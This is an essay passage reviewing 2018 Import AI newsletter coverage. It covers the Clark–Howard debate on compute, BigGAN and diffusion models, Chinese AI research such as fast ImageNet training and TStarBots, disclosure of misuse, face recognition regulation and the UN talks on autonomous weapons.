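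Clark had set out the broader argument in issue 106, in his item on Tencent's fast ImageNet training. He wrote that deep learning advances by experiment, so a computer is rather like a telescope, and whoever has a bigger one can see further. He feared that research would divide into "low compute" and "high compute" environments, widening the gap between universities and companies. He also predicted a "rich get richer" effect in that issue's item on Google software that designs neural networks.

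Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai disagreed with Clark's comment on the Tencent result that "advantages accrue to people with big computers." Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, described how he, Andrew Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov rented 16 Amazon machines with eight GPUs each and trained a standard network until the correct label was among its top five guesses 93% of the time. The run took 18 minutes and cost $40. It was 40% faster than Google's entry in a public speed contest, which used the same number of processors but on a system closed to the public.

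Much of the speed came from simple changes. The team trained on small images first and enlarged them as the network improved. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to squares, which alone cut training time by 23%. They borrowed one trick from Tencent's paper and kept the software that ran the machines as simple as possible.

Howard wrote that he had heard for 25 years that big results need big computers, and that this had "never been true". Researchers had invented dropout, the Adam training algorithm and the LSTM (the kind of memory OpenAI Five used) without large machines. He also argued that large companies get more than their share of publicity, which can distort what researchers choose to study and leads commentators to believe that only those companies can compete. Anyone could now rent a huge computer for a few minutes, so a radiology centre could train on its own images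 and a small laboratory could run the ImageNet tests that reviewers expect. Finally, he thought that opening the field to millions of people would achieve far more than helping the largest organisations, whose staff he described as a small, homogeneous group in a few places. He was friendly about Clark and praised the newsletter as part of the effort to open up AI.

Clark covered the result generously in issue 107 and told readers about the disagreement. He conceded that Howard's examples were interesting but said he still had an intuition that large computers might matter, and he promised to write down predictions that could prove him wrong. He also said $40 was still rather expensive, given how many experiments people might want to run.

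That remark points to the weakness in Howard's evidence. The $40 paid for one run of a finished recipe, and Howard's post does not include the cost of finding it. At that price, a thousand experiments cost $40,000. Clark's telescope argument was about the number and size of experiments a laboratory can afford, and cheap runs help rich laboratories as well as poor ones.

The history of the ImageNet contest also supports Howard. *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, a set of slides on the project, lists the times. An entry in October took 13 days on one rented machine. By April, fast.ai needed just under three hours on one machine, about a hundred times faster, thanks to newer chips and better methods. Using 16 machines and some further tricks gave only another tenfold speedup.

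Clark's issue 107 also described a case where a lot of computing power achieved little. Google researchers used an automated search to look for a replacement for backpropagation. The best candidates learned faster than backpropagation at first but were no better by the end of a long training run.

BigGAN's results partly support both sides of the argument. Most of the improvement before truncation came from size, and a laboratory could not have repeated the work for $40. But truncation needed no extra training, and BigGAN-deep did better than BigGAN with about half the weights.

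### What overtook BigGAN

The next big advance in image generation came from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in many steps. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) compares one directly with BigGAN-deep. Individual images were of similar quality, but the diffusion model produced more variety, including close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench (a kind of fish) without a person holding it. Colyer had guessed that progress with GANs would soon level off and that the field might need something new.

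Diffusion models overtook GANs without being more efficient. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a diffusion model with 675 million weights only matched a GAN with 166 million, and noted that diffusion models usually take longer to make an image.

By 2025 researchers were testing the claim in Clark's headline on people. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, but Pavão had chosen difficult cases. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, and their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Results still depend heavily on which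 images are chosen, as they did with BigGAN's samples. Generated faces were once easier to spot, but *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often failed to recognise faces made by GANs and even rated them more trustworthy than real ones.

The argument about compute continues, now partly inside Anthropic, which Clark helped to found. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that better algorithms accounted for a large part of the recent gains in AI capabilities. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though compute still mattered for AI research. His colleague Jared Kaplan gave reinforcement learning as an example of such progress. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities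 for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes it as the stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gains came from algorithms.

McCandlish's two points are compatible, because researchers need computers to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

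(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, doubling compute while labour stays the same makes progress 37% faster, which is close to Clark's telescope argument. Howard was right that better algorithms could produce much of the progress, but his claim that anyone could rent enough compute looks weaker now. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 1,500 times the compute that OpenAI estimated for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. A model could fall far below that limit and still cost vastly more than $40 to train.

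## Chinese research, misuse and government policy

A Chinese company and a Hong Kong university carried out the fast ImageNet training that prompted the argument between Clark and Howard. Clark covered a good deal of Chinese research that quarter, mostly as he covered other research, by explaining the method and giving the scores. Rivalry between states came up in the items on competitions, armies and surveillance.

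### Three results from China

*Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes training ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 75.8% accuracy in 6.6 minutes on 2,048 GPUs. The team used a batch size of about 64,000 to keep that many GPUs busy. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, so one pass through them takes only 20 updates. The full run of 90 passes takes about 1,800 updates, compared with 450,000 at a batch size of 256. Each update therefore has to change the weights much more, which tends to make the finished network less accurate.

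One remedy was LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), an existing method that sets the size of the change separately for each layer:

change = γ × η × (‖w‖ / ‖g‖) × g.

Here w is the layer's weights, g is the gradient (the direction that most affects the error), and γ and η are constants the researchers choose. Dividing by the size of g and multiplying by the size of w makes every layer change by the same fraction of its own size, so no layer changes too much in one step.

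The team also did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which are faster but round very small values to zero, and switched to 32 bits for the LARS step. Clark mistakenly told readers that LARS did the switching. He also quoted a comparison in which LARS raised accuracy from 73.2% to 76.2%. In the paper's step-by-step test, LARS raised it from 60.6% to 71.9%, and the rest of the gain came from exempting some of the network's settings from a penalty on large values.

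The other difficulty was communication, because all the GPUs must combine their results before each update. Passing data round a ring of 1,024 GPUs takes 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 steps. Jia and colleagues put the GPUs in groups of 16 and connected only the group leaders in a ring, which takes 4 × 15 + 2 × 63 = 186 steps. This and other changes raised the combined speed of 1,024 GPUs from 9% to 99% of the ideal. Doubling the GPUs to 2,048 cut the 8.7-minute training time by only a quarter.

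In issue 108, Clark described warehouse robots from City University of Hong Kong, Fuzhou University and the company Metoak Technology. Each robot steers itself using a laser scanner and does not communicate with the others. The researchers trained them in simulation with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Twenty robots first learned to move around without colliding, and the researchers then trained the resulting network further with 58 robots in more complicated layouts. In tests, the network worked with 100 robots at once and with robots that did not cooperate.

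A robot crossing an empty floor might also take a curved path, or wander around its goal instead of driving up to it. The researchers added software that recognised such situations and handed control to a conventional steering formula. The system worked on real machines too, including a Baidu shopping cart, in mock warehouses and offices, though Clark gave no success rates or collision counts. He thought it was legitimate to criticise reinforcement learning for having done little productive work in the economy. He saw this system as progress, although these robots were not yet doing such work either.

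The third result concerns StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds bases and may command over a hundred units. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes two programs from Tencent that played a reduced version of the game, always on the same map and with both sides playing the Zerg species.

Even putting up a building takes several commands, so the team wrote 165 "macro actions" that bundle such sequences. A hundred of them order the forces in one of ten zones to attack another. The experiments used only three of that hundred, so the first bot chose among 68 actions. It chose one about every two seconds and received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training took one to two days on one GPU and 3,840 CPUs. The bot played about 7 million games before it could beat the hardest built-in opponent 75%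 of the time.

| Opponent | TStarBot1 (learned) | TStarBot2 (hand-written rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7, the hardest built-in opponent that does not cheat | 90% wins | 99% wins |
| Level 9, which gets extra resources | 97% wins | 98% wins |
| Level 10, the hardest | 81% wins | 90% wins |
| Human players of middling to good rank | 2 wins, 9 losses | 2 wins, 7 losses |
| The other bot | Always won | Always lost |

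TStarBot1 beat TStarBot2 with an early mass attack by cheap units, which TStarBot2 could not counter. TStarBot1 relied on the same attack against human players, and lost consistently once they realized this. Sun and colleagues suspected that its training opponents used too few strategies, and suggested self-play to fix this.

Clark reported most of the scores correctly, but he gave the first bot a win rate of about 99% on levels 5 to 8, although it won only 90% of its games at level 7. He also wrote that the layered actions of the second bot, TStarBot2, made it easier for reinforcement learning to find good moves. TStarBot2 did no learning, and its 90% win rate reflects how well Tencent's programmers knew the game. Clark's broader conclusion holds up better. He thought the amount of hand-tuning showed that StarCraft II might be too hard for existing algorithms without significant changes.

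### Rivalry and cooperation

Issue 108 also covered the ActivityNet challenge, in which programs label, locate and describe what people are doing in videos. Baidu won the labelling task and Shanghai Jiao Tong University won the locating task. On one of the additional datasets, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing beat DeepMind. Clark pointed out that the technology had obvious uses in surveillance, and thought such contests might take on "a nationalistic or competitive overtone".

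Some of this work involved institutions in both China and the United States, however. A joint team from Renmin University of China and Carnegie Mellon won the third task, describing the videos. Two of the TStarBots authors also had posts at American universities.

Clark wrote most directly about the Chinese state in issue 102, after reading a translated article by You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua. The university was building a laboratory for military intelligence, where military needs would guide some of the basic research, and another for work with less direct military use. This is military-civil fusion, China's policy of developing technology jointly for both purposes. Clark wrote that Western governments rely more on private companies, so civil uses of AI had moved well ahead of military ones. He called China's state-led approach a "gamble" whose outcome would help determine the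 balance of power in this century.

Clark inferred a lot from one official's account of his university's plans, but he had better evidence for the American half of the comparison. In issue 101 he reported that staff at large technology companies were protesting against sales to the US government, and argued that firms with offices and customers everywhere were reluctant to work for one state. Van der Merwe drew a similar contrast in issue 107 when writing about the Pentagon's new AI centre.

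In issue 103, van der Merwe summarised a report on military-civil fusion by the analyst Elsa Kania, who pointed to cooperation between Baidu and a state-owned defence company. She recommended that foreign organisations assess the risks of their Chinese partnerships and monitor partners with clear military links. Van der Merwe agreed that a system like this was wise, but stressed that managing the risks of AI would require international cooperation.

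China's president, Xi Jinping, also called for cooperation. He wrote in a letter to a technology conference that AI raised problems in law, security, employment and ethics that required "deeper international cooperation and discussion". Clark reported the letter without comment in issue 113, citing the state news agency Xinhua. The letter, as he reported it, contained no concrete proposal to other governments, so it is weak evidence of what China would do. The plans of a Tsinghua vice president are not much stronger evidence of a coming contest. Baidu took a small practical step towards cooperation that autumn when it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations that works on ethical practice. Van der Merwe reported this in issue 119.

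Chinese AI is now competitive but still depends on foreign chips. The Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained that model on H800 chips from the American company Nvidia.

Van der Merwe's other Chinese stories were about companies operating across borders. In issue 105 he reported that the Chinese firm CloudWalk would supply mass face recognition to Zimbabwe's government in return for access to a database meant to hold data on millions of Zimbabweans. Zimbabwe had no law protecting their biometric data. Van der Merwe thought the data could be valuable for training CloudWalk's systems on a more racially diverse set of faces. He saw two problems in the deal: authoritarian governments were a huge market for surveillance, and companies were moving their data collection to countries with lax rules.

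In issue 106 van der Merwe reported leaks about a Google search engine for China that would block results on human rights, democracy and protests. By issue 112 a senior scientist had resigned over the project, reportedly one of five people to do so. Google had promised in June not to build AI whose purpose violated accepted principles of human rights. Van der Merwe found it hard to judge whether the project broke that "carefully worded" promise, and thought the more relevant question was what standards such companies should meet. In issue 114 he reported that Google had confirmed the project to the Senate while denying that a launch was close. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

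### Should researchers state the harms?

Clark's argument began with what he called the omni-use nature of AI. In issue 105 he gave three examples: software that recognises people in varied poses can also track them, navigation software for disaster relief can also steer a weaponised consumer drone, and lip-reading software can help deaf people or be used to eavesdrop on strangers. Because researchers cannot separate the good uses from the bad, he wanted them at least to discuss both.

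The lip-reading example came from a paper by DeepMind and Google that Clark had covered a week earlier. The researchers trained a network on 3,886 hours of video of people speaking. On 37 minutes of new footage, its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of those spoken, was 40.9%. Professional lip-readers had error rates of 86.4% or 92.9%, depending on how much context they had. The researchers said they wanted to help people with speech impairments and did not mention surveillance. Clark called this omission "a missed opportunity". He also wrote that enough data and compute made many such problems "trivial", although this system still made about four errors for every ten words spoken.

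Clark made the same complaint in issue 109 about the London software that finds a pedestrian again on another camera. Its makers had tested it on recordings of up to 1,261 people from six cameras. He did not make the complaint about the Tencent and Peking University system for following a walking person, although he covered that system in the same issue and called it surveillance in his subheading. The researchers had tested it on a wheeled robot, indoors and on a rooftop.

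Games were a less obvious case. In issue 102 Clark reported that DeepMind had trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams raid each other's bases, in a version of the shooting game Quake III. The agents played about 450,000 training games and developed their own internal rewards. After twelve hours of practice against a fixed pair of agents, two professional games testers still won only 25% of their games. Clark thought this work, like the StarCraft research and his employer's Dota project, had a more "militaristic flavor" than earlier AI research. He wanted researchers to think harder about how they presented such results and who might take inspiration from them.

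He was less demanding when OpenAI released something. In issue 103 he noted that the magazine IEEE Spectrum had written up his concerns about DensePose, Facebook software that maps the people in a picture onto a 3D body model. He added that AI researchers weren't working hard enough on misuse, citing voice cloning and faked videos of politicians as further examples. Directly above this he had announced Glow, an OpenAI image generator that readers could try on pictures they uploaded, but he didn't mention misuse there.

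Brent Hecht, a computer scientist who chaired a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, wanted to make disclosure routine. He proposed changing peer review, in which other scientists judge a paper before publication, to encourage authors to discuss possible abuse. He argued that naming a harm tells other researchers about a problem they need to solve, which requires details. Clark, in a note in issue 107, wanted disclosure to win the public's trust and improve the way people talk about AI, and a vague paragraph might be enough for that.

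Hecht acknowledged that many computer scientists thought the effects of their work were not their problem, though he heard this less often than ten years earlier. Disclosure also has practical problems. Authors are poor judges of distant consequences and have a reason to pick mild ones, and a detailed account of a misuse could help someone carry it out. Disclosure also doesn't prevent misuse, since the lip-reading system would have been just as useful to a spy if the paper had mentioned spying. However, Clark saw that use from the paper alone, so authors could describe at least the obvious harms with little effort.

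In issue 119 Clark praised Shaobo Guan, who had built a tool for generating and adjusting faces, for voluntarily including a section on ethics. Guan warned that the training data was not representative and asked what realistic fake faces would do to people's trust in what they see.

The idea reached the large conferences in 2020, when NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, which asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects and lets them answer no or "not applicable" with a reason. ICML has required impact statements since 2024, but offers a standard sentence for authors who see nothing they need to highlight. Disclosure is now a normal part of submitting a paper, as Hecht wanted, though authors can comply without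 naming any harm.

### Face recognition and the lawmakers

In July, Brad Smith, Microsoft's chief legal officer, called for an independent US commission on face recognition. He wanted it to consider whether humans should oversee police use of the technology and whether shops should put up signs when they use it. Clark thought such a panel could help, because governments would probably be the largest users of these systems and needed willing companies to build them. He also offered a "don't get too excited" interpretation: large companies can afford to comply with regulation, while start-ups may struggle. This gives Microsoft a possible motive for seeking regulation.

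Van der Merwe supplied most of the evidence that rules were needed. In issue 105 he reported a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots (he wrote 2,500). The software wrongly matched 28 members. Van der Merwe gave the error rate as 5% overall and 39% for non-white members, but the ACLU had found that 39% of the false matches were people of colour. About a fifth of Congress was non-white, so the error rate for that group was roughly 10%.

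Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80% rather than the 99% Amazon recommended for important uses, and that the mugshot collection was itself biased. Van der Merwe accepted the point about bias but said it was exactly what worried the critics, since police would use the same kind of collection. In issue 107 he described an FBI system with more than 50 million searchable photographs. He noted that a database of everybody might be less racially biased than one of people with criminal records, but would be much worse for privacy.

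Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the leaders of the House subcommittee that had heard Clark testify, called for a national AI strategy in a report he covered in issue 114. They also asked for steadily rising federal research spending and, "at minimum", an agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products. They warned that American leadership was no longer guaranteed, and cited an estimate that China would overtake the United States in research spending by the end of 2018. Clark called this significant given that the US spent about $500 billion a year, a figure that covers all research, not just AI.

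He mostly quoted the report and recommended reading it in full. Van der Merwe had been more critical of the government in issue 102, when he reported on a petition complaining that a White House summit on AI had excluded the public. He found it hard to see any benefit in what he called the country's "complacency".

### Autonomous weapons

In issue 110 Clark introduced the UN talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves through an interview with their chairman, Amandeep Gill, who had to get 125 states to agree. A week later van der Merwe reported that most countries wanted to move towards a ban, while others wanted a commitment to keep "meaningful human control". The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed any new measures. The group needed consensus to act, so it agreed only to talk again in April 2019. Van der Merwe saw the talks as practice for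 more serious agreements on military AI, and so found their failure worrying.

Two of his other items help explain the difficulty. Britain defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee said this set the bar so high that the definition was effectively meaningless. Former US navy secretary Richard Danzig had argued that human intervention was too weak to control military systems built for speed, which casts doubt on the "human control" compromise. In a Brookings survey that van der Merwe summarised in issue 111, Americans opposed developing AI for warfare by 38% to 30%, but supported it by 47% to 25% if adversaries were doing so.

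The five countries that blocked progress in 2018 did not vote together in 2023, when the United States supported a UN General Assembly resolution stressing the urgent need to address the dangers of autonomous weapons and Russia opposed it. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules.
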